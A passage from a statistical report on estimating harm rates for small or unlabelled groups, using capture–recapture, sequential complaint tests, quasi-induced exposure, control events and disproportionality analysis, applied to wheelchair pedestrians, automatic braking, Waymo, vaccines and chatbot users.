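Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, applied the two-list method to deaths between 2006 and 2012. One list contained the 185 pedestrians coded as wheelchair users in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), NHTSA's census of fatal road crashes, which draws on police reports. The other contained 107 found by searching US newspapers for headlines containing "wheelchair". The researchers matched records by date, place, age and sex, and found 37 deaths on both lists.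 Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 528 deaths in total, with an interval of 409 to 647.

They divided by 25.5 million person-years of wheelchair use, taken from a Census Bureau survey. The result was 2.07 deaths per 100,000 person-years, compared with 1.52 for the general population, a ratio of 1.36. Without the estimate of unlisted deaths, the conclusion would have been the opposite:

| Deaths counted | Number | Per 100,000 person-years | Ratio to general population |
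|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as wheelchair users in FARS | 185 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| On either list | 255 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 528 | 2.07 | 1.36 |

More than half of the 528 deaths are inferred, so the finding depends on the method's assumptions. The true number would be even higher if the sources were positively dependent, and lower if matches were missed. About 14 missed matches would be enough to bring the ratio down to 1. Kraemer and Benton address that concern well by tracing 67 of the 70 deaths found only in newspapers to FARS records of pedestrians with no wheelchair code. FARS had therefore recorded almost all of these deaths, but not the group the victims belonged to.

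Overlap between lists can also give a rough estimate of relative reporting. FARS had the wheelchair code for 8 of the 28 women in the newspaper list (29%) and 29 of the 79 men (37%). The ratio of these percentages gives a *b* of 0.78 for women relative to men. With so few women, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.5, so the difference could be due to chance. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* compared police and hospital records in Malawi and also found that police data were more likely to include male victims.

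The overall ratio of 1.36 combines groups with very different ratios. Men who used wheelchairs died at 1.8 times the rate of men in general, while women who used wheelchairs died at a slightly lower rate than women in general. Among people over 65, wheelchair users also had a lower estimated rate. Both of these lower rates could be due to chance.

The survey behind the denominator did not cover people living in institutions such as nursing homes. If a car killed a nursing home resident, the death could still be counted in the numerator, which would make the rate too high. The denominator also does not account for how much people travel. If wheelchair users crossed half as many streets per year as other people, a ratio of 1.36 per person would become 2.7 per crossing. Kraemer and Benton's figure measures the burden on wheelchair users as a population, and it may greatly understate the danger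 each time one of them crosses a road.

Georgetown University Medical Center confused a rate with a share when it headlined its announcement *Majority of Car-Pedestrian Deaths Happen to Those in Wheelchairs, Often at Intersections*. The estimate works out at about 75 wheelchair users killed a year, and the announcement gives a total of nearly 5,000 US pedestrian deaths a year, so wheelchair users accounted for about 1.5% of them.

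### Working from a single stream of complaints

Capture–recapture needs two lists that identify the same people, but a company or regulator more often has one stream of complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect harm to a group from such a stream. It compares the group's share of reports with its share of a reference population, which is everyone who could have made a report. For a loan algorithm, that is everyone who applied for a loan.

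These shares are *c* and *p* in the notation used so far, and the method tests whether *c*/*p* exceeds a chosen threshold, *β*. To relate reports to harms, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the number of reports divided by the number of harms. The reports include mistaken ones, so the ratio can be above 1. It is *ρ* for the whole population and *ρ₁* for the group. The proof takes three steps.

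1. By Bayes' rule, *c*/*p* equals the group's reports per person divided by the population's reports per person.
2. Reports per person are harms per person multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. So *c*/*p* = (*ρ₁*/*ρ*) × relative risk, where relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the population average.
3. If *c*/*p* is at least *β*, and *ρ₁*/*ρ* is at most some limit *B*, then the relative risk is at least *β*/*B*.

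Suppose a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and the analyst assumes that the group has at most 25% more reports per incident of harm than average. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4.

Dai and colleagues call the limit *b*. It differs from relative reporting as defined earlier because it compares the group with the population average, which includes the group itself. The difference is small for a tiny group, but if half of all harms fall on a group whose members report twice as readily as everyone else, they report only 1.33 times as readily as the average.

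Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who repeats an ordinary significance test after each one will eventually raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use *sequential tests*, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. In one of them, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and makes a series of bets that the group's share of reports is above the threshold.

Suppose the group is 10% of the population and *β* is 2, so the threshold is 20% of reports. With a stake of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the analyst's dollar by 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the dollar can grow only by luck. The chance that it ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten. With 29 groups to test, the target rises to $290. The real test also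 adjusts the stake as reports come in.

The researchers applied this method to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They estimated each group's share of vaccinated people by multiplying published shares for age and sex. With *β* set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The exercise was easier than a real search because the researchers already knew which side effect to examine.

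They also used 2019 US mortgage data, counting a loan refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. These data contain the true refusal rates, so the researchers could simulate different patterns of complaint and check whether the flagged groups had suffered more harm. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings, with 115 groups and *β* set to 1.2.

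| Who complains | Highest *ρ₁*/*ρ* for any group | Reports before first alarm | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly refused applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 |

The test did well under all three patterns, but the mathematical guarantee was much weaker than the results. With a *B* of 2.7, a *β* of 1.2 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.44, which is no evidence of extra harm. Increasing *β* to 1.8 raises that minimum only to 0.67, and in the first pattern it increased the average wait from 638 reports to more than 16,000. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests also tend to take longer to flag the smaller one.

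The method assumes that *p* is known, which is reasonable for vaccines and mortgages because governments publish coverage figures and loan applications. For children who meet robotaxis, *p* is unknown. If the group in the 1.4 example makes up 10% of the assumed population and 17.5% of reports, but its real share of exposure is also 17.5%, then *c*/*p* falls to 1 and the guarantee falls to 0.8.

Dai and colleagues also exclude catalogues like the AI Incident Database, because their method needs individual reports about one system. The method therefore can't turn the threefold figure for adolescent girls into a relative risk.

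### Why user ratings do not settle it

Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which can serve as reports. Few users rate replies, and unhappy users are more likely to. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show that ratings alone cannot separate the quality of the replies from users' willingness to rate them.

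Take an invented set of 1,000 replies with 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. All three rows below fit those numbers exactly:

| Good replies | Satisfied users who leave a rating | Dissatisfied users who leave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3.75% |
| 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 15% |

With two observed counts and three unknowns, infinitely many other combinations also fit, and collecting a million ratings would not help choose between them.

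Morandi and Viswanathan simulated ratings for a public set of chatbot replies, 62.5% of which were good according to GPT-4's scores. In the main simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The plain average of the ratings put the share of good replies at 26%. Four statistical models with no firm outside information gave estimates from 30% to 85%. A fifth model included the assumptions that roughly 7% of satisfied users leave ratings and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Its estimate was 55%, with an interval of 38% to 72%.

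That success was partly due to the simulation's set-up. Outside information helps only if it is roughly right, and here the model assumed that 7% of satisfied users leave ratings, which is the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range the simulation drew from. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to leave ratings, the same model missed by 12.5 percentage points, while the plain average missed by only 2.5.

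Comparing teenagers with adults would require knowing how likely each group is to leave a thumbs-down after a bad reply. If teenagers are half as likely as adults to do so, their ratings will understate their relative rate of bad replies by half. A company could find out by having reviewers judge a random sample of conversations from each group, whether or not the user left a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking their model against a small labelled sample of this kind.

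### When the record does not name the group

FARS held nearly all the wheelchair deaths that Kraemer and Benton found, but often didn't record that the person used a wheelchair. When such labels are missing, analysts sometimes estimate the probability that each person belongs to the group. A common US method for race and ethnicity combines a person's surname with the make-up of their neighbourhood. Someone with a 30% probability of belonging to a group then counts as 0.3 of a person in both that group's harms and its exposure.

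Weighting each harm by the user's estimated probability of being in a group can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 30 are minors, and age-guessing software gives every user a 30% probability of being a minor, which is correct on average. The chatbot harms six of the 30 minors (20%) and four of the 70 adults (about 6%). The weighted count assigns three of the ten harms to minors and seven to adults, so the estimated rate is 10% for both groups. The estimated rate ratio is 1, while the true ratio is 3.5.

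Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a formula for this error. For a harm rate, it depends on two unknown quantities. One, *ε*, is the average error in the group probabilities among people who suffered harm, and the other, *ε′*, is the average error among people who did not. If *w* is the group's weighted rate, *v* the overall rate and *g* the group's true share of the people counted, then:

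bias = [(1 − *w*) × *v* × *ε* − *w* × (1 − *v*) × *ε′*] ÷ *g*

In the chatbot example, 60% of harmed users are minors, but the software's average for them is 30%, so *ε* is −0.3. Among unharmed users, 24 in 90 are minors and the software's average is also 30%, so *ε′* is about 0.033. With *w* and *v* both 0.1 and *g* 0.3, the bias is −0.1. Subtracting it from the estimated rate of 10% gives the true rate of 20%.

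An analyst who lacks the labels can't calculate *ε* and *ε′*, so Wastvedt and colleagues propose a *sensitivity analysis*. The analyst chooses a plausible range for each, corrects the estimate using the extreme values, and reports the lowest and highest results. Repeating the calculation on resampled data accounts for the uncertainty due to chance. The results can still miss the true rate if the chosen ranges leave out the true values of *ε* and *ε′*. If the chatbot analyst knew that 30% of users were minors but allowed *ε* to vary only between −0.1 and 0.1, the corrected rate for minors would run from about 7% to 13%, well below the true 20%.

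The probabilities are often least accurate for the smallest groups. Wastvedt and colleagues cite accuracy scores for the surname method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores are between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 0.7% of a sample of 10,000 health insurance enrollees, so estimates for them are also uncertain because they rest on few people. In most of the researchers' simulations, chance contributed more uncertainty than errors in the probabilities.

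The researchers tested the method on an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis, comparing its false alarm rates across four racial and ethnic groups. They used records of 100,000 women on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Some differences between groups remained even with large errors in the probabilities, provided those errors were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes. When the researchers assumed that the errors and mistakes were perfectly correlated and that the average probabilities were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

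Wastvedt and colleagues argue that the errors are probably unrelated in their case, since an unusual surname should not affect a woman's bones. The same argument would be hard to make about software that guesses the ages of chatbot users. A 14-year-old who writes like an adult is more likely to be classed as an adult, and may therefore miss the safeguards meant for minors. If those safeguards work, the misclassified teenagers are also the most likely to be harmed, and the weighted count will understate the rate of harm to minors.

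## Using other recorded events as a measure of exposure

A police database that lists pedestrians hit by cars also lists cars hit from behind while waiting at red lights. The waiting drivers did little to cause those crashes beyond being on the road. If such crashes happen to drivers roughly at random, a group that makes up 12% of the drivers hit from behind probably makes up about 12% of traffic. An analyst can then use 12% as *p*, the group's share of exposure, without a survey or a mileage figure.

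A recorded event used to measure exposure is called a *control event*. Its frequency should depend on exposure and not on the system or trait under study. Traffic researchers have used control events since the 1960s, and drug regulators use reports of side effects in a similar way.

### Innocent drivers as a sample of traffic

Thorpe published an early version in 1964 that did not require anyone to decide who was at fault. *Identifying and improving exposure measures* (Wundersitz and Hutchinson, 2008) explains that Thorpe assumed every two-vehicle crash has one driver at fault and one innocent driver. He also assumed that a group's share of the at-fault drivers equals its share of single-vehicle crashes.

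Suppose young drivers have 20% of single-vehicle crashes and make up 15% of all drivers in two-vehicle crashes. They must be 20% of the at-fault drivers and 10% of the innocent ones, because the two shares must average 15%. The ratio of 20% to 10% means that they cause twice as many crashes as expected from their presence on the road. If *S* is the group's share of single-vehicle crashes and *T* its share of drivers in two-vehicle crashes, the ratio is *S* ÷ (2*T* − *S*).

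Wundersitz and Hutchinson doubt that single-vehicle crashes can stand in for fault in this way. Speeding on an empty road and pulling out into too small a gap are different failings, and a group may be prone to one but not the other. The formula can also give impossible answers. If young drivers had 32% of single-vehicle crashes and were 15% of the drivers in two-vehicle crashes, the formula would put their share of innocent drivers at −2%.

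*Quasi-induced exposure* avoids the problem by taking fault from police reports. Researchers keep only the two-vehicle crashes in which exactly one driver was at fault, and treat the other driver as a random draw from traffic. Here is an invented set of 1,000 such crashes:

| | Young drivers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | 200 | 800 |
| Not at fault | 100 | 900 |

A group's *relative involvement ratio* is its share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of innocent drivers. For young drivers that is 20% ÷ 10%, or 2.0, and for everyone else it is 80% ÷ 90%, or 0.89. Dividing 2.0 by 0.89 gives an odds ratio of 2.25, which estimates how many times as often young drivers cause crashes as other drivers with the same exposure. This is the rate ratio formula from the start of the report, with *c* = 0.2, *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.1, where *p* is estimated from the innocent drivers.

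The uncertainty due to chance depends on all four counts. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

√(1/200 + 1/100 + 1/800 + 1/900) = 0.13

Multiplying 0.13 by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives 1.29. The 95% interval runs from 2.25 ÷ 1.29 to 2.25 × 1.29, or 1.7 to 2.9. The smallest count contributes most to the error, so a million extra crashes among older drivers would barely narrow the interval.

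This method works only if police assign fault correctly. Bias against a group distorts both of its totals, because each wrongly blamed driver moves from the innocent total to the at-fault total. Suppose young drivers are as safe as everyone else, and in 1,000 crashes they are the at-fault driver 150 times and the innocent driver 150 times. If police wrongly blame them in 20 crashes, the counts become 170 at fault and 130 innocent, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 1.37.

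Jiang (2005), in *An Investigation of the Underlying Assumptions of Quasi-Induced Exposure*, assigned fault in Michigan crashes using the hazardous action that police had recorded for each driver, such as failing to yield. Jiang discarded the two-vehicle crashes in which both drivers or neither had been at fault, which were about 7% of those from 2000.

Innocent drivers must also be representative of traffic, and differences in speed can prevent that. Jiang cites a finding that cars on freeways travel about 7 mph faster than heavy trucks, so they overtake trucks more often than trucks overtake them. If the overtaking driver usually causes the collision, trucks will be the innocent party more often than their share of traffic would predict. The method will then make trucks look safer than they are and cars more dangerous than they are.

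Part of this assumption can be tested with the crash data alone. If victims are random draws from traffic, the proportion of men among the drivers hit should be the same for at-fault men and at-fault women. *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* (1993) shows how to check this with a standard test of independence. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because if at-fault men and women both hit slow vehicles more often than those vehicles' share of traffic would predict, their victims will match each other but won't represent traffic.

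### Checks against roadside counts and travel surveys

Researchers have also compared innocent drivers with outside evidence about who is on the road. In *An Empirical Validation of Quasi-Induced Exposure*, Lighthizer (1989) counted passing drivers and vehicles along Interstate 94 in six Michigan counties, mostly from rest areas, and compared them with the innocent parties in six years of crashes on the same road. Jiang used a 2001 survey in which observers at 168 Michigan sites noted drivers' sex, approximate age and vehicle while checking seat belts. Jiang also estimated each age group's mileage from a national telephone survey of households.

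| Source of comparison | Group | Share of traffic | Share of innocent drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthizer's roadside count | Men, among car drivers | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| Lighthizer's roadside count | Pickup trucks, among all vehicles | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| Seat belt survey, Michigan | Men | 58.8% | 55.9% |
| Seat belt survey, Michigan | Drivers aged 16–29 | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| Seat belt survey, Michigan | Drivers aged 60 and over | 9.7% | 12.0% |
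| Travel survey, Michigan | Drivers aged 15–19 | 3.9% of miles | 10.1% |
| Travel survey, California | Drivers aged 15–19 | 5.1% of miles | 6.0% |

The method does well for sex and less well for age and vehicle type. An analyst who relied on the innocent drivers in Lighthizer's data would conclude that pickups cause crashes about 2.5 times as often, relative to other vehicles, as the roadside count implies. Lighthizer suspected that pickups had become more common between the crashes (1982 to 1987) and the count (1988). That may explain some of the gap, but their numbers would have had to grow very quickly to explain all of it.

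The Michigan figures for teenagers are the most worrying for studies of small groups. If the travel survey is right, using innocent drivers as the measure of exposure would understate teenagers' rate of causing crashes, relative to other drivers, by nearly two-thirds. Jiang did not trust the survey enough to draw that conclusion. Only 41% of the households approached had responded, and Jiang scaled up the answers using the number of people of each age because the number of drivers was not available.

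Even perfect mileage figures might not match exposure estimated from crashes that drivers didn't cause, because those crashes also depend on how much traffic a driver meets per mile. Teenagers may also be worse at avoiding other people's mistakes. If so, the number of teenagers in crashes they didn't cause partly measures skill, and the method gives a wrong estimate of their exposure.

Two later studies compared innocent drivers in crashes with drivers in a national roadside survey in the US. *Validating the representativeness assumption of the quasi-induced exposure method* (2021) used crashes of all severities. Sex and vehicle type did not differ significantly, but age was only "marginally similar". *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019) used fatal crashes involving three or more vehicles and left out the first innocent driver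 in each. The remaining innocent drivers matched the survey on sex, vehicle type, time and road type, and the differences in age were too small to matter in practice.

Jiang also checked whether the method would detect a known drop in exposure. In April 1997 Michigan began restricting driving by new young drivers between midnight and 5 a.m. Before the law, an average of 70 innocent 16-year-old drivers a year were in crashes during those hours. Afterwards the average was 25, a fall of 64%, compared with a fall of 22% for drivers of all ages. The method detected the change, though nobody had independently measured how much less the 16-year-olds were driving.

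All of these checks concern drivers. Pedestrians in crash records are not a random sample of people on foot, because a child who runs into the road is more likely to be hit than an adult who waits at the kerb. For pedestrians, the method is more useful for comparing the vehicles that hit them.

### Cars with and without pedestrian braking

Many new cars can brake automatically when they detect a pedestrian ahead. To find out whether this works, researchers compare cars with and without the system. They may not know how far either group drives, so they measure exposure with a control event, usually being struck from behind. The system monitors the road ahead, so it should have little effect on whether the car is hit from behind.

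With invented numbers:

| | Pedestrian crashes | Control crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the system | 30 | 600 |
| Cars without it | 80 | 1,200 |

Each count is exposure multiplied by a rate. Dividing pedestrian crashes by control crashes within a row cancels that row's exposure and leaves 0.05 for equipped cars and 0.067 for the others. If both kinds of car have the same rate of control crashes, the rate ratio for pedestrian crashes is 0.05/0.067 = 0.75. The standard error, from the same formula as before, is √(1/30 + 1/600 + 1/80 + 1/1,200) = 0.22, and the interval runs from 0.49 to 1.15. The best estimate is 25% fewer pedestrian crashes, but chance could account for the difference.

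Equipped and unequipped cars might have different rates of control crashes. If equipped cars brake unexpectedly, the cars behind may hit them more often, which would make the system look better than it is. MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, checked this using mileage data for cars with and without automatic braking. It found that equipped cars had a "reduced or neutral" rate of being struck from behind, and took this as support for the method. This eases the concern about sudden braking, but a reduced rate would make the system look worse than it is. If equipped cars were struck 10% less often per mile, the true ratio in the invented example would be 0.68 instead of 0.75.

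Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, applied this design to Swedish crashes between 2012 and 2022. Cars with pedestrian braking hit 438 pedestrians and were struck from behind 1,361 times, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were struck from behind 4,206 times, a ratio of 0.40. The first ratio is 0.80 times the second, so pedestrian braking was associated with 20% fewer pedestrian crashes, give or take 10 percentage points. Pedestrians who were hit had about equally severe injuries whether or not the car had the system.

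How often a car is struck from behind may not reflect how often it meets pedestrians. More than half of these control crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 60 km/h or more, compared with 8% of the pedestrian crashes. If equipped cars spent more of their time on fast roads, they would be in more control crashes without meeting many pedestrians, and the system would appear to work even if it did nothing. Amin and colleagues largely answer this objection by showing that the reduction was 20% on both slow and fast roads, so a different mix of roads can't explain the overall result.

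*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) measured the exposure of US cars in two ways, by the number of years they had been insured and by crashes of a type that automatic braking for pedestrians should not affect. The system was associated with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, depending on the measure. The study included only models on which the system was optional, which helps because equipped cars otherwise tend to be newer and better in other ways.

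The results for darkness are harder to interpret. Cicchino found no evidence that the systems worked in the dark without street lighting. Amin and colleagues estimated a 17% reduction in darkness, with a margin of 18 points either way, and a 20% reduction in daylight. The reduction in darkness was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the system works less well at night. Dividing the ratio for darkness by the ratio for daylight gives 1.04, with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.4. Their Swedish data are therefore compatible with no difference, or with a system that loses its whole benefit after dark. Amin and colleagues also put all darkness into one category, so crashes under street lamps could hide the effect on unlit roads.

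Road workers and emergency crews wear reflective, high-visibility clothing so that drivers will see them. Crash records seldom describe what a pedestrian was wearing, so the evidence on how automatic braking responds to such clothing comes from test tracks. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) had three 2023 cars approach an adult-sized mannequin at 40 km/h while varying its clothing and the road lighting. AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested 2024 and 2025 models on a closed course and lists high-visibility clothing among the conditions that may still cause problems.

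Results for other vulnerable groups are often reported only as part of a larger total. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, a category that combines pedestrians, cyclists, scooters and wheelchairs. Wheelchair users are such a small part of this category that the 9% would hardly change if the systems never detected them. CChIPS's *Estimated Injury Risk for Child, Teen, and Adult Pedestrians Struck by Vehicles*, a plan for a new study, cites earlier research showing that children are hard for these systems to detect and avoid, but Amin and colleagues don't separate their results by the pedestrian's age.

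### Comparing children with adults

The same kind of crash data could show whether a system protects children as well as it protects adults, without anyone knowing how often cars meet children. The analyst needs the ages of the pedestrians that each kind of car hit. Again with invented numbers:

| | Children hit | Adults hit | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the system | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
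| Cars without it | 20 | 200 | 0.10 |

Dividing 0.20 by 0.10 gives a contrast of 2.0. To see what this means, write *q* for children's share of the pedestrians that a car meets. For cars with the system:

children hit ÷ adults hit = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × (children's harm rate ÷ adults' harm rate) × *b*

The cars' total exposure has already cancelled, and *b* is relative reporting as before. The same equation holds for cars without the system. If *q* and *b* are the same for both kinds of car, dividing one equation by the other removes them as well:

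contrast = (children's harm rate with the system ÷ without it) ÷ (adults' harm rate with the system ÷ without it)

The result would be the same whether children were 5% or 30% of the pedestrians on the street, and even if the police missed half of all injured children. The comparison would also work for wheelchair users, who often aren't identified in US fatal crash data, as long as the police are equally likely to miss them whichever kind of car was involved.

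The interval is wide, from 0.92 to 4.3, because the crashes involved so few children. The standard error is √(1/12 + 1/60 + 1/20 + 1/200) = 0.39, and more than half of the variance comes from the 12 children that equipped cars hit. If the proportions stayed the same, about a quarter more crashes of every kind would lift the whole interval above 1.

A contrast of 2.0 can arise even if the system does not harm children. The system could halve the risk to adults and leave the risk to children unchanged, or reduce the risk to adults by three-quarters and the risk to children by half. Control crashes can separate these possibilities. Suppose equipped cars were struck from behind 1,000 times and the others 2,000 times. The ratio for adults is then (60/1,000) ÷ (200/2,000), or 0.6, and the ratio for children is (12/1,000) ÷ (20/2,000), or 1.2. For all pedestrians together it is 0.65. A manufacturer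 could therefore truthfully advertise 35% fewer pedestrian crashes even though the data show no benefit to children. The interval for the children's ratio, 0.6 to 2.5, is too wide to rule out a benefit.

The contrast gives the wrong answer if the two kinds of car meet children in different proportions. Parents may be more willing to pay for safety features, and they drive past schools more than most people do. Suppose children are 10% of the pedestrians that ordinary cars meet but 15% of those that equipped cars meet. That difference alone would produce a contrast of 1.6, so the system's real contrast would be 2.0 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.3. If the share for equipped cars were 18%, the apparent disadvantage to children would disappear.

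Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing cars of the same model with and without the system, as Cicchino did, on the same kinds of street and at the same times of day. They should also compare crashes from the same years, because equipped cars are newer and their crashes happened later, when fewer children may have been walking to school. If large SUVs are more likely to have the system, their shape matters too, since a tall bonnet may hide a small child from the driver.

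For robotaxis, the comparison would be with human drivers. *q* could differ a lot here because a robotaxi company chooses where its cars operate and where they wait between trips. Reporting could also differ, because robotaxi collisions with children attract attention, which would raise *b* for the robotaxis and make them look more dangerous to children than they are.

The crash counts are also still very small. If two of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's data involved children, and children made up 10% of the pedestrians injured by human drivers in the same places (the two and the 10% are invented), the contrast would be 3.6, with an interval from about 0.7 to 19.

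### Testing the method on Waymo

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crashes can show what happens when an analyst uses control events instead of mileage. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers and counted 13 crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car, a rate per mile 0.60 times that of human drivers. An analyst who had only crash data and used these crashes as the control events would assume that the true ratio was 1, and would therefore divide every other result by 0.60.

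| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human drivers, using mileage | Ratio to human drivers, using control crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) | 1 by assumption |
| Ran into vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.68) |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) | 0.40 (0.05 to 3.0) |
| Hit a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) | 2.0 (0.57 to 7.0) |

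Someone with only the crash data would still conclude that Waymo's cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead. But the estimated rate of crashes with cyclists would rise from roughly the same as human drivers' to twice as high. Chance could explain either figure, but a newspaper would be much more likely to report the second.

If Waymo's cars avoid being struck, perhaps by slowing down earlier and more smoothly, the control event is invalid, because the system under study affects how often it happens. In that case, the mileage figures are correct and the difference is the method's error.

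The cars might also have had less traffic behind them. According to Teoh and colleagues, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and 48% happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. If those figures reflect where and when the cars drive, a Waymo car may have fewer chances of being struck per mile than the average human-driven car. Mileage would then overstate the cars' exposure to other vehicles, and the control crashes would give a fairer comparison for collisions with vehicles. They would still be a poor measure of exposure to pedestrians, since a road with little traffic can have many people on foot. A third possible explanation is chance, because the interval for the 0.60 just includes 1.

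Control crashes have one advantage over mileage. If Teoh and colleagues excluded too many of Waymo's minor crashes, and this lowered the count of every crash type by the same proportion, the mileage ratios would all be too low, but the ratios based on control crashes would be unaffected.

A stricter control event, such as being hit while stopped at a red light, would be harder to dispute. A car that has been stopped for ten seconds can do almost nothing to avoid being hit, whether a person or a computer is driving. Waymo's cars were stationary just before 28 of their 64 crashes, so a larger dataset might contain enough such cases. Police reports on human drivers would also need to record whether the car was stationary.

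### From drug reports to chatbots

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. They therefore compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the same share for other drugs, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver injury, as do 2,000 of the 200,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the *proportional reporting ratio* is 4.0.

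The *reporting odds ratio* is the ratio of liver reports to non-liver reports for the new drug, divided by the same ratio for the other drugs. Here it is (40/960) ÷ (2,000/198,000), or about 4.1. The calculation has the same form as the pedestrian braking one, with liver injuries in place of pedestrian crashes and all other side effects in place of control crashes.

The other side effects are often bad control events, because the drug may cause them too. If the new drug also caused rashes, and this led to 3,000 more reports, liver injury would fall to 1% of the drug's reports. The proportional reporting ratio would then be 1.0, and would no longer reveal the liver problem, although just as many patients had it. Publicity can raise the ratio without any extra injuries, because a news story about liver damage may prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Regulators therefore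 use these ratios to decide what to investigate rather than to measure risk.

The same calculation can compare groups of patients taking one drug. An analyst could check whether young men account for a larger share of reports about heart inflammation after a vaccine than of reports about sore arms. The analyst would not need to know how many young men had the vaccine. But if young men are half as likely as other people to report a sore arm, and equally likely to report heart inflammation, the ratio will be twice as high as it should be.

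For a chatbot, a control event would have to occur in proportion to a group's use, regardless of the quality of the replies. The group's reporting rate relative to other users would also have to be the same for the control event as for the harm. Billing complaints are unsuitable when the group is teenagers, because their parents usually pay. Complaints about wrong answers are little better, because a teenager who uses the chatbot for homework may find more errors than an adult who uses it for company. The same weakness in the model could also cause both the errors and the harm.

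Service outages look more promising. An outage interrupts whoever is using the chatbot, much as an inattentive driver hits whoever is in front. The company could count the interrupted conversations by age group without relying on complaints. The outages would have to be spread across the day and the year, since one on a Tuesday morning in term time would interrupt few teenagers.

An outage is far more likely to interrupt a two-hour conversation than a two-minute one, so the number of interrupted conversations reflects hours of use, not the number of conversations. It therefore has the same weakness as hours, because the chatbot can influence how long a distressed teenager keeps talking.

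The contrast used for children and adults doesn't require a control event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 40 verified complaints about harmful replies to teenagers and 120 about harmful replies to adults in the three months before it updates a chatbot. In the three months after, it receives 30 and 45. The ratio of teenage to adult complaints rises from 0.33 to 0.67, a contrast of 2.0 with an interval of 1.1 to 3.6. Complaints fell for both groups, but the update seems to have helped adults more.

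That conclusion holds only if teenagers' share of use and their relative willingness to complain were the same before and after the update. A school holiday could change their share of use, and a well-publicised lawsuit over a teenager's death could change who complains. The company could check for such shifts by giving the update to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves over the same three months.

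## Estimating exposure from surveys, counts and usage figures

Only the company can count the conversations that an outage interrupted, so outsiders have to estimate exposure from travel surveys, roadside counts, surveys of chatbot use or the usage figures that companies publish. They often multiply a total by an estimated share. For example, if a chatbot has 40 million users in a country and a survey suggests that 5% of them are minors, the estimate is 2 million minors. Any error in the total or the share carries over into the harm rate.

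### How uncertain exposure affects the rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 40 recorded harms among those 2 million minors, a rate of 20 per million. If the company had counted its users exactly, the only random error would come from the number of harms. The relative standard error of a count is about one divided by its square root, here 1/√40, or 16%. Multiplying this by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 1.36. Dividing and multiplying the rate by that factor gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 27 per million.

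Now suppose the number of users has a standard error of 25%. The squares of independent errors add:

√(1/40 + 0.25²) = √(0.025 + 0.0625) = 0.30

The factor rises to 1.79, and the interval widens to about 11 to 36 per million. The user count now contributes 71% of the variance, so recording more harms would narrow the interval very little. Even with an unlimited number of recorded harms, the factor would still be 1.63 in each direction.

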